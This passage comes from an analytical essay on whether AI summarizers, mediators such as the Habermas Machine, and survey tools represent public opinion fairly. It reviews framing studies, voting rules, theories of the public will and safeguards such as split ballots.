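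*LLM or Human?* (2026) asked people to choose between research abstracts written by a human, edited by a model or written from scratch by a model. Without labels, participants couldn't reliably tell them apart and showed no clear preference. With labels, 55% chose the model-edited version. Their preference seems to have depended more on what they knew about the author than on the writing itself.

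A direct test for consultations would not be difficult. Officials and a model could summarize the same replies, and the people who sent them could rate both summaries without knowing who wrote which. DeliberationBank already has the opinions and the rating method, and mainly lacks summaries written by officials. The nearest evidence is the British test of Consult, in which reviewers agreed with the tool at least as much as they agreed with one another. That test covered sorting replies into themes but not writing a report.

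### Newer models

The main studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Within the studies, though, newer or more capable models were not consistently better. GPT-5 represented speakers in the European Parliament far more evenly than the other models did, and larger models generally scored a little higher in DeliberationBank. But Gemma 3 and Qwen3 changed the tone of interviews more often than the much older GPT-3.5, and the more capable models in *Frame In, Frame Out* produced more framing than the weakest ones.

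*DOCKET* (November 2026) tested a related skill. It had models write comments on proposed US regulations and compared them with comments from the public. Among the real commenters, companies mostly wrote about costs, unions about safety and law firms about legal authority. The models failed to reproduce this range of concerns. About 60% of their claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the claims in human comments, and fewer than 1% drew on experience. A model that summarizes real replies should do better, because it doesn't need to invent people's stories. But if it has the same preference for procedural points, it would be most likely to cut replies based on experience, such as a shopkeeper's account of a bad winter.

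The other study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), tested models that judge summaries. It gave each model 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, reversing the order within each pair the second time. The models' preferences depended heavily on which summary came first. If a council asks a model to choose the fairer of two draft reports, the answer will therefore probably depend partly on the order of the drafts.

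## Statements written to win agreement

A council could ask a model to summarize what residents think or to write something they will accept, and a text can succeed at one of these tasks while failing at the other. Suppose an AI mediator reads the 100 high-street replies and writes, "Our high street should be safe, welcoming and good for business." Most of the 50 residents who want to close the street to cars would agree, and so would most of the 35 who don't, but the statement doesn't report either group's view on the closure.

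If 80 residents had opposed the closure, an accurate summary would have to change, but the mediator's statement could stay the same and still win almost everyone's agreement. High endorsement is therefore evidence that people accept the wording, but much weaker evidence of what they want. A common-ground statement can still be useful if it proposes a definite plan, such as a weekend closure, and the council doesn't claim that residents asked for it.

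### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named its AI mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of deliberation inspired it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine as a "caucus mediator", which hears from each person privately before proposing something the group might accept. In their experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

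1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A writing model reads all the opinions and produces 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller prediction model estimates how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's written opinion.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning statements.
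5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and their votes select one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The software uses the Schulze method in both the simulated and the real elections. This method compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters because a model may write many of them.

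Participants never see the candidate statements that lose the simulated election. The prediction model was trained on earlier participants' rankings to estimate how much a person would agree with a statement, so predicted agreement largely determines which statements participants vote on.

### The UK experiments

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, but only 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one of six members as mediator and offered that person a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this test did not include critiques. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers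 allowed for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine was therefore somewhat better than an amateur at winning agreement, but there is less evidence that it was better at describing the whole group.

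Critiques made the statements more popular. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but one version of the machine was not given them. People still preferred the statements that used the critiques.

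Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. They used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions would put the statement where it was. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the original statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that their critiques had some effect. But a statement can also move towards the middle of the line by becoming vaguer, which would raise the minority's measured weight without including any of its reasons.

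The researchers also used ablation, removing parts of the machine to see which ones mattered. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay by the machine's designers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly. The machine's success thus seems to depend more on picking statements that people will accept than on writing them well.

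Taking part also changed people's opinions. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the difference between the shares of people on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 would score 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points after people used the machine, but did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. In two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had started with. A common-ground statement may therefore describe a group fairly well by the end, partly because the process has moved people towards it. This probably isn't unique to AI, since opinions converged similarly when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

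In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion moved in the same direction across groups on some questions. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. The designers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant relationship. This is some evidence against a slant in the machine, but the test covered only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a modest slant.

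### Several statements instead of one

A convener can avoid much of the pressure towards vague wording by asking for several statements, each written for a different part of the public. Fish and colleagues developed a method for this, generative social choice, which combines language models with voting theory. It produces a fixed number of statements, called a slate, and matches each person to one of them.

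With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The process prompts a model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it. It then assigns the 20 people who rate the statement highest to it and repeats the search with everyone else.

The researchers proved that this process meets a standard they call balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, a slate fails the standard if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at least θ but are all matched to statements they rate below θ.

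In the high-street example, 25 residents worry about lost trade. Suppose they would all give at least 8 out of 10 to "Closing the street would ruin local shops". If 20 of them got statements they rated below 8, those 20 would form a neglected group. So at most 19 can get such statements, and at least six must get one they rate 8 or higher. The 10 residents worried about disabled access are too few to have this guarantee with five statements, but a group of 10 would be large enough with ten. The convener's choice of slate length therefore affects which minorities have a guarantee.

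The proof assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, so the researchers also tested the method on real people. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans and produced five statements. They matched a new sample of 100 people to these statements in equal groups. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Each person judged a statement picked from the five to suit them, which is an easier test than using a single statement for everyone.

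The definition of representation matters even when there are several statements. Fish and colleagues considered counting people as represented by several statements that each captured part of their view, but concluded that in their setting this would produce vague, inoffensive statements.

### How the counting rule changes the winning text

If the council wants a single statement, it has to decide how to combine people's preferences. Suppose five residents rate three candidate statements from 0 to 10:

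| Statement | Each of three supporters | Shopkeeper | Disabled driver | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Close the high street to cars." | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 | 0 |
| "Close it at weekends, with access for deliveries and disabled drivers." | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6.4 | 3 |
| "The high street should be safe, lively and open to all." | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Each statement can win:

- Under the Schulze method, full closure wins because three of the five residents prefer it to each alternative.
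- Under a utilitarian rule, which picks the highest average, the weekend closure wins.
- Under a Rawlsian rule, which looks only at the least satisfied person, the vague statement wins.

The residents' opinions are the same each time, but the council would read a majority demand, a compromise or a slogan depending on the counting rule. The rule frames those opinions for the council, much as selective emphasis does in a summary.

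Fish and colleagues' method gives the model the number of people the statement has to satisfy, and this setting has a similar effect. In this example, full closure wins if the number is three, the weekend closure if it is four, and the vague statement if it is five.

The designers of the Habermas Machine had reasons to use rankings instead of averages. Averaging assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If one supporter of full closure rated the weekend plan 5 instead of 7, the plan's average would fall to 6.0 and full closure would win. Rankings prevent this tactic, but they ignore how strongly people feel. The Schulze method picks full closure even though its supporters rate the weekend plan only 3 points lower than full closure and the disabled driver rates it 7 points higher.

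The prompt may matter more than the choice between similar rules for combining rankings. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of producing a single statement on a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings made little difference. Telling a model to be specific raised its statements' score for how easy they were to act on, from 1.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale with one AI judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with another.

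Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements are less representative because people are less likely to recognize them as their own. This is plausible, but their two judges disagreed. In clear-cut comparisons between a specific statement and an ordinary one, one judge found the specific statement more representative 26% of the time and the other 87%. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and the users did not rate the statements.

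### Is agreement the right goal?

Several political theorists object that the Habermas Machine is built on a mistaken idea of deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whether it is morally inclusive. According to Zaghouani's summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and did not think deliberation should be structured to reach it.

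Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement, confines people to private exchanges with software and reduces their role to writing and rating opinions. On this view, people deliberate by answering one another's reasons in public, and a text that everyone accepts can't replace that. Palomo Hernández also objects that AI controlled the political agenda because a model wrote the discussion questions. This criticism of the experiments is fair, although the designers vetted the questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. A council using the machine would normally choose its own question.

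The designers anticipated part of the objection to consensus in their original paper, arguing that a group statement can include a range of opinions and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In the 2026 essay, they add that a statement could include both the group's agreements and its remaining disagreements, and that the machine should only produce proposals for people to accept or reject. They defend private participation because it reduces pressure to please others, but concede that it may lose the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet.

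A statement that sets out a disagreement would answer much of the criticism, but the machine doesn't select for such statements. In the experiments, the endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and the prediction model estimates the same kind of agreement. A shopkeeper might think a statement describes the dispute fairly without personally agreeing with all of it. To select for accurate accounts of disagreement, the designers would need to ask people whether the statement represents both sides fairly and train the model to predict those answers.

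The designers are more open about prediction errors. Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 essay that no model is likely ever to predict people's preferences perfectly, and that it is hard to keep the errors from subtly biasing the result. The model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, struggle to express their views or differ from the people in its training data. Participants' own votes in the later steps give some protection, but they can't bring back a statement that lost the simulated election because of a wrong prediction.

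The essay also concedes that people could misstate their opinions to influence the result, and that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might lead to "short, bland statements". The original experiments used groups of five or fewer, so they provide little evidence about what the machine would write for a whole town. The designers suggest finding common ground in groups of ten and then combining the groups' statements in stages. Each stage would be easier to check, but it would also select for agreement again, so the final statements might still be bland.

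### When a model joins the discussion

Some AI mediators take part in a live conversation instead of collecting private opinions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested such mediators with 879 people and $7,200 in real donations. Groups of three chatted by text for five minutes about how to divide money among three charities, and each person proposed a split before and after the chat. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

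One experiment compared facilitators built on three models. The other, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that summarized the discussion, a more active one that asked questions and prompted people to give reasons, and no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, but there was little room for improvement because people had a financial reason to agree and most groups ended up close to full agreement anyway. The result doesn't show that facilitation would fail in a group with a serious conflict.

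Facilitation changed how groups divided the money. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the more active facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Each discussion covered three charities, making the average share 33%, so a drop of 5.5 points is substantial. The researchers had not planned this analysis and compared nine charities, which makes a chance finding more likely. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for either difference (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more influence by repeating them. If so, a facilitator could change a group's decision without favoring any charity.

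Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the measurements don't show greater inclusiveness. Messages were spread about as unevenly among the three participants with a facilitator as without one, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. The summarizing facilitator wrote 186 words per discussion on average, while the three participants together wrote 128. The experiments had no human facilitators, so they can't show whether a person would have influenced the groups less.

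## Whether framing makes the public will an artefact

Suppose two honest conveners each survey a large random sample of the same town. One asks whether residents support closing the high street to cars, and 45% say yes and 55% say no. The other asks whether they support opening it to pedestrians, and 60% say yes and 40% say no. The first convener reports a majority against the plan and the second a majority in favour. Both described the plan accurately and counted correctly, so a councillor who wants to follow the public will has two conflicting results to choose between.

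The case illustrates a general argument:

1. Defensible designs give different results.
2. No design is neutral.
3. Nothing independent of all designs settles which result is right.

If all three premises are true, the public will in any report seems to be an artefact, something the consultation's designer produced rather than found. According to *Policing Opinions*, some sociologists take this view, while others hold that public opinion is just what polls measure. Neither view helps the councillor much, because the first leaves no public will to follow and the second makes both majorities genuine.

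### Bourdieu on polls

The best-known sceptic, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, objected in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973) to three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought these assumptions distorted the results even when pollsters made no technical mistakes.

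Bourdieu's team searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education and found fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963, but more than 200 from the years after the unrest of May 1968. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and rarely whether the curriculum should change. Bourdieu concluded that pollsters mostly ask about the worries of people in power. The two high-street conveners could share this bias however they worded their questions, because the council chose cars as the issue and residents might have named rents or empty shops.

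Bourdieu also objected to how pollsters treat people who don't answer. In his example, 20% of respondents favour the government, 50% don't, and 30% give no reply. Leaving out the 30%, as if the poll were an election, turns the result into 71% against. It also hides the fact that women were generally less likely than men to answer, especially on political questions.

Bourdieu thought the main function of a published percentage was to make a policy look legitimate. He said politicians who used to claim that God was on their side now claimed that public opinion was. A recent example is the Canadian government's claim that its AI strategy was exactly what Canadians had asked for.

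Bourdieu's own evidence, however, doesn't support the title of his lecture. He reports that working-class respondents gave more authoritarian answers than others on moral questions, such as relations between parents and children, but were more favourable to changing the social order. He could know this only because survey answers contained real patterns. He accepts that polls can be useful to social science if researchers treat them rigorously. His phrase "a pure and simple artefact" refers to front-page percentages presented as the opinion of the nation, not to everything a survey can show.

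### Riker on voting rules and agendas

The American political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of voting, in his book *Liberalism Against Populism*. Suppose the town divides into three equal groups, which rank three plans for the high street as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen pedestrians | Full closure | Weekend closure | No closure |
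| Cautious residents | Weekend closure | No closure | Full closure |
| People who want one simple rule | No closure | Full closure | Weekend closure |

Two-thirds of residents prefer full closure to weekend closure, two-thirds prefer weekend closure to no closure, and two-thirds prefer no closure to full closure. Each plan loses to another, so no plan is the one the majority wants. If the council votes on two plans at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. A chair who wants full closure can first put weekend closure against no closure. Weekend closure wins that vote and then loses to full closure.

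*Can Populism Be Defended* explains that when Riker called such results arbitrary, he meant that they could not reflect a true structure of preferences, not that they were random or unpredictable. He believed this was the general condition of politics, and that it undermined what he called populism, the idea that voting reveals a popular will that governments must carry out. Riker says populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

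Results can also conflict without a cycle. One option can beat every other head to head and still lose under a different counting rule, as happened with the three statements about the high street.

The usual objection is that Riker showed what can happen, not what does happen. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a blog post, makes this objection and cites later research that found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional. Majority cycles can't arise if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. No closure, weekend closure and full closure form such a line. The cycle in the table depends on the third group, which ranks the middle option last, and few real residents may think that way. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has also disputed many of the historical cycles that Riker described.

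Riker's point about agendas holds despite these objections, because a convener can stop an option from winning by leaving it off the form, even when majority preferences don't cycle.

### How often sound designs disagree

The premise that defensible designs give different results holds for many questions, but more for some than for others. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 50 years of American polls and argued that collective opinion is mostly stable, and that when it changes, it usually responds sensibly to events and new information. Individuals may answer erratically, but their errors largely cancel out in a large sample.

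This is good evidence against the idea that polls record noise. It is weaker evidence that different designs agree, because a trend can only be measured by repeating the same question. The "welfare" experiment shows that polls can record more than noise and still depend on wording. Its two wordings always produced different levels of support, but the gap between them stayed fairly steady for two decades. A big sample also doesn't cancel out a frame that pushes everyone the same way.

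Changes over time are therefore usually safer to report than levels, if the convener keeps the design the same. Large majorities are also safer to report than small ones, because a 15-point wording effect produces opposite majorities only if support under the less favourable wording is between 35% and 50%. If the conveners had found 70% and 85% support, they would still have agreed about what most people wanted.

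### Whether any design is neutral

Every wording of the high-street question carries associations. "Closing" suggests loss and "opening" suggests gain, and a question that used both words would still have to put one first. Some designs are still more slanted than others. Supporters and opponents of the plan could agree to reject a question that contained a false claim, asked about two things at once or assumed the answer, even if they disagreed about cars.

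One way to find such standards is to ask people on both sides to judge a question before anyone knows the result. "Do you agree that children deserve a safe, car-free high street?" would fail this test. But both of the conveners' wordings might pass, which is a problem for anyone defending polls. Shared standards rule out some designs, often many, but they still leave more than one.

The premise is therefore true if it means that no single design is uniquely neutral, but false if it means that all designs are equally good. Because some designs are better than others, designers can reasonably choose only within a range, and their power depends on how much results vary within that range.

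### Considered judgement as a standard

One possible way to decide between conflicting results is to use what the political scientist James Fishkin calls the considered judgement of the public, meaning what people would think if they had a better opportunity to consider the issue. Deliberative polling, which he developed, estimates this by asking a random sample of people for their views after they have discussed the issue. In the high street case, the sample would hear both descriptions of the plan and listen to traders and disabled drivers. Their final answers would seem to deserve more of the councillor's attention than either survey.

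Framing effects often shrank in experiments where people heard competing frames, which gives this proposal some support. But Revel and Pénigaud point out that the judgement is hypothetical, so the council can't attribute it to the rest of the town, which never had the discussion. They also note that participants still choose among options the organizers set. Someone also has to write the briefing material and pick the speakers. Considered judgement is therefore also the product of a particular design, though there are good reasons for choosing that design.

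Experiments could partly settle whether the public will can serve as an independent standard. Two teams could each write a balanced briefing, without seeing the other's, and run separate deliberations in the same town. If the results regularly matched, it would be much harder to say that the organizers had produced them. Conversations with AI models shifted opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls, which is a small hint that such agreement is possible. However, two processes can shift opinion in the same direction and still end with different majorities.

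People can also agree on which result counts without knowing which is right. Voters can accept a referendum's outcome even if different wording might have produced a different winner, because they knew the question and the counting rule in advance and both sides had a chance to campaign. The result then has authority even if no popular will existed before the vote. A consultation lacks this authority if the convener alone sets the terms and can change them after seeing the replies.

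### Representation that helps form opinion

The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks it is a mistake to search for a public will that exists before anyone represents it. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence" in which researchers expect governments to respond to citizens' preferences but find that those preferences depend on context. Disch attributes the dilemma to the researchers' expectations rather than to a failing of mass democracy.

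Interviewed by Gentile Fusillo (2022) in *Seeing Like a Representative*, Disch argues that representing a group helps to create it, and criticizes the picture of representation as a transmission belt that carries a ready-made group's wishes to the people in power. With the slogan "We are the 99%", for example, the Occupy movement named a conflict and invited people to see themselves as one side of it. Disch doesn't think politicians can make up groups as they like, because the people they claim to speak for may not respond as they hope.

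On this view, the convener who asks about pedestrians invites people who both drive and walk to answer as walkers. A report with the heading "access for disabled people" may turn the people behind ten separate complaints into a group the council has to deal with. Disch would ask which groups a process brings into politics, which it pushes aside, and whether there is a pattern. Disch judges legitimacy by reflexivity, roughly how well the political system brings out objections from the people it represents.

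This approach also draws attention to people a perfect survey of the town would miss. As a city councillor in Ann Arbor, Michigan, Disch sees a need to represent future residents and people who can't afford to live there. On climate policy, this sometimes means working against the interests of current constituents.

Disch's account has more difficulty explaining why it would be wrong for a convener to shape opinion to suit itself. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. An AI mediator can offer a proposal that no resident had thought of, but it doesn't give residents control, because they can't vote out the mediator or its developer.

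### A guide that does not bind

Revel and Pénigaud take a middle position. They accept that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that no fact about it exists apart from the procedures people use to represent it, but they still think some representations are reasonable. They count a representation as reasonable if it responds to real changes in people's preferences, offers an interpretation through which the public can reflect on itself, and could be wrong.

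The requirement to respond to real preferences gives a simple test of the artefact argument. If the same two questionnaires were used in a town where nearly everyone hated the plan, both conveners would report large majorities against it. Because their results depend on the residents as well as the design, calling them the designer's product alone is misleading. A vague common-ground statement does much worse on this test because it could stay the same even if residents' views changed.

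Revel and Pénigaud compare a reasonable representation to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't prescribe a route. They give several reasons why a representation produced by AI should guide decisions and never bind them. Voters can understand how an election counts their votes, but they can't see how a model weighs their words. A model can't be held accountable for its choices the way an official can. People would find it hard to contest a system they believed was wiser than they are. More generally, if any report could be presented as a perfect expression of the people's will, its critics would seem to oppose the people.

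The distinction between guiding and binding may be hard to maintain in practice, since a summary with no formal power can still determine the outcome if the minister reads nothing else. Revel and Pénigaud recognize the related danger that leaders will use such reports to justify what they have already decided.

But they are too optimistic about open questions. They propose a tool called an AI Reflector, which would help people think through an issue in their own words and then summarize what everyone wrote. In a table comparing methods, they rate the framing in ordinary polls as "heavy" and in AI Reflectors as "none". Someone would still have to choose the topic, though, and the model would offer people facts and counter-arguments while they were forming their answers. In the American experiment on immigration, ratings differed after an AI interview even though the model was instructed only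 to ask questions.

### What the two surveys tell the council

The two conveners' results are more informative together than separately. If the pedestrian wording only moved people towards yes, 45% of residents support the plan under both descriptions, 40% oppose it under both, and 15% give an answer that depends on the wording. If it also moved some people towards no, the dependent group is larger. Either way, the council knows that the town is closely divided and that neither side has a secure majority.

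The 15% might have mixed feelings, or might have understood the two questions differently. Bourdieu thought that anyone interpreting a poll should first find out which question people believed they were answering. Suppose these residents want a weekend closure. "Closing the high street to cars" makes them think of a permanent ban, so they say no, while "opening it to pedestrians" makes them think of a Saturday market, so they say yes. If everyone else would take a weekend closure as their second choice, it would beat no closure by 60 to 40 and full closure by 55 to 45. The opposite majorities would then have been a sign of a missing option, and a third survey that included it could reveal a preference that neither design could show.

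If the 15% have mixed feelings, there may be no hidden majority to find. The councillors would then have to decide for themselves and defend the decision on its merits, without claiming that the public had made it. In this case, the artefact argument is right that framing produced the majority. But it doesn't apply to the close division, the reasons residents gave or the finding that support is nowhere near 80%, because both surveys could establish these.

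### Influence and manipulation

If every design influences answers, influence alone can't make a consultation dishonest. The most useful signs of manipulation are intent, concealment and unequal control. A council would show all three if it privately tested ten descriptions of the closure, picked the one that won the most support and published only that result. It would have sought a particular answer, hidden how it got it and given opponents no say in the wording. The honest convener who asked about pedestrians also controlled the wording, but didn't choose it to get a particular answer and would readily publish it.

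These features can occur separately. X deliberately instructed Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, but the instruction was public, which let researchers connect it to the imbalance they had found. In the experiment on hidden persuasion, the researchers concealed the chatbot's instruction to argue against a person's views. The convener may not have intended a slant that comes from a model's training. But if staff learn that the slant favours their plan and keep the model for that reason, they are acting much like the council with ten descriptions.

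Intent is usually harder for outsiders to establish than what the convener disclosed or who had a say in the design, because a convener can almost always give a respectable reason for its choice of words. Control over the design matters even when everyone means well. In an election campaign, a party that dislikes its opponent's description of an issue can offer its own. In a consultation, a resident who dislikes the council's description can complain about it in a reply, but the other residents will already have answered the council's question.

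### The officials who summarize now

Defenders of AI tools may reasonably object that this sets too high a standard, since no human method produces a neutral account of the public will either. Officials who draw up a list of themes from a sample can miss whole topics. If 500 of 50,000 replies raise a particular concern, officials who read 200 replies at random have about a 13% chance of seeing none of those 500. Citizens' assemblies also depend on the bodies that sponsor them and tend to inherit their questions, according to Revel and Pénigaud, and typically only 8 to 13% of the people invited accept.

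Sometimes nobody will use the replies unless a model summarizes them. Noveck writes in the Reboot Democracy essay that governments collect input they cannot process, and that residents' ideas disappear into "bureaucratic silence". Most public servants have never had systematic training in whom to consult, what to ask or how to make sense of the answers.

When a government is deciding whether to adopt a tool, the fair comparison is therefore with what it would otherwise do, since every method falls short of the ideal. That comparison includes more than accuracy. A single model may repeat the same mistake in every department, whereas different officials make different mistakes. A minister can also ask an official to explain a judgement and hold that person responsible for it. But a researcher can rerun a model on the same replies with a different prompt, which would be slow and expensive with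 a team of officials.

A government that announces that "the public wants" something claims too much if its evidence shows only that some volunteers raised a concern. This is true whether an official or a language model wrote the summary, and similar claims by officials in the past don't make the announcement more accurate.

### Acceptance among people who lose

A council might care less about finding the true public will than about reaching a decision that the losing side can accept. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI could strengthen it. The 181 participants, all American crowd-workers, voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

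The researchers randomly varied whether participants first had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and views, and whether they saw a map of the interviewees, arranged by how strongly a model predicted each would support each proposal. About half had the interview, and about half saw the map. Those who saw the map could open a person's profile and hear clips from the interview, and had to explore three profiles with different levels of support. Everyone then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote.

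The effects of the map, in standard deviations, were much larger for people who hadn't had the interview. The figures for interviewed people follow from the published coefficients:

| Outcome | Effect of the map without an interview | Effect of the map after an interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the decisions | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | +0.34 | +0.11 |
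| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.09 |

Only the first two effects in the middle column were clearly different from zero. The effect on willingness to abide by the decisions, the measure closest to losers' consent, was uncertain (p = 0.06). The interview alone made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people may have felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing.

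The map did not measurably change people's support for the policies, so the extra trust probably didn't come from persuading them to support the policies. However, the comparison group saw little more than the result and a brief justification, and almost any information about the other participants might have increased trust, so the experiment can't show which part of the map mattered. The decisions also had no practical consequences for anyone.

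The researchers' method also shows how easily a convener could manufacture a majority. They drew different selections of profiles from the same pool of interviews, depending on how each participant had voted, so that the map would fit the decision. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with average predicted support of 41 out of 100, and opponents saw one with an average of 63. The averages for the other two proposals also fell on opposite sides of 50. The researchers chose this method over altering people's scores because a mismatch between someone's words and their score might have reduced trust.

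This technique was legitimate in an experiment with ethical approval. In a real consultation it would be manipulation, and the trust ratings suggest that many participants would not notice. In follow-up interviews, some people said they had wondered whether the vote percentages were real. One was reassured by hearing their own recording and concluded that the profiles came from real participants, which was true, although the researchers had chosen those profiles to produce the result on the screen.

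## Safeguards and how well they work

Each safeguard acts on one step between the question and the report, so it can't correct a fault introduced at an earlier step. For example, if a council asks the public a loaded question, even a fair summary of the answers will reflect the question's bias.

### Randomizing wording and order

If supporters and opponents can't agree on how to describe the plan, the council can use both descriptions. Suppose it surveys a random sample of 1,000 residents and asks 500 of them, chosen at random, about "opening the high street to pedestrians" and the other 500 about "closing the high street to cars". Support is 50% under the first wording and 41% under the second. The standard error of the gap is

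√(0.50 × 0.50/500 + 0.41 × 0.59/500) ≈ 0.031

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 3 and 15 points, and the wording almost certainly made a difference.

The council should report both figures with their wordings, because their average, 45.5%, doesn't answer either question and also depends on how many people received each version. If 800 residents had received the pedestrian wording and 200 the car wording, the same opinions would have produced an average of 48.2%.

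Splitting the sample raises the margin of error for each figure from 3.1 points to about 4.4. An experiment of this size can also easily miss a smaller wording effect. To measure the gap to within 3 points, the council would need about 2,100 people for each wording.

Randomizing the order of the answer options prevents any one option from always benefiting from its position. Averaging the results across orders makes more sense for answer options than for questions, because neither order of the options is more correct than the other. When the order of the questions affects the answers, as in the experiment on Communist reporters, readers need both results because each question's context depended on the order.

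An AI interview can include a split-ballot test if the software picks the wording before the conversation starts. If the model instead adapts the wording to each person, comparing the versions no longer isolates the effect of the wording. A split ballot also cannot reveal support for an option that none of the versions include, such as a weekend closure.

### Testing questions on simulated respondents

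A split ballot can compare a few wordings, but a council may start with twenty drafts. Some researchers try out questions on simulated respondents by asking a language model to answer as if it were a particular person. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey of the Baltimore area. For each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered, as that person, 22 questions that would be new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before the survey began, so the model couldn't have learned the results in training.

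When ranked by average answer, the questions came out in a fairly similar order for the simulated respondents and 1,161 real ones (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match). The simulated respondents were much worse at predicting how widely answers would vary (0.31) and which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), although the two groups differed little on these mostly everyday topics.

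The simulated respondents were also too alike and too well informed. When asked where they would prefer to live, 75% of them chose to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of real residents. The model predicted that 4% of people would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the true figure was 56%. A pretest with simulated respondents could therefore easily fail to show that half the residents can't answer a question.

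A convener worried about framing needs a comparison of alternative wordings, which Bafna and colleagues did not make. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) came closer in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used simulated respondents to recreate an experiment in which Americans saw news frames about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and rated federal spending. The frames shifted people's answers on the matching topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but shifted simulated answers by 0.64 with a Qwen model and 0.45 with a Gemma model. The researchers' improved method reduced these shifts, but they were still at least three times as large as in people.

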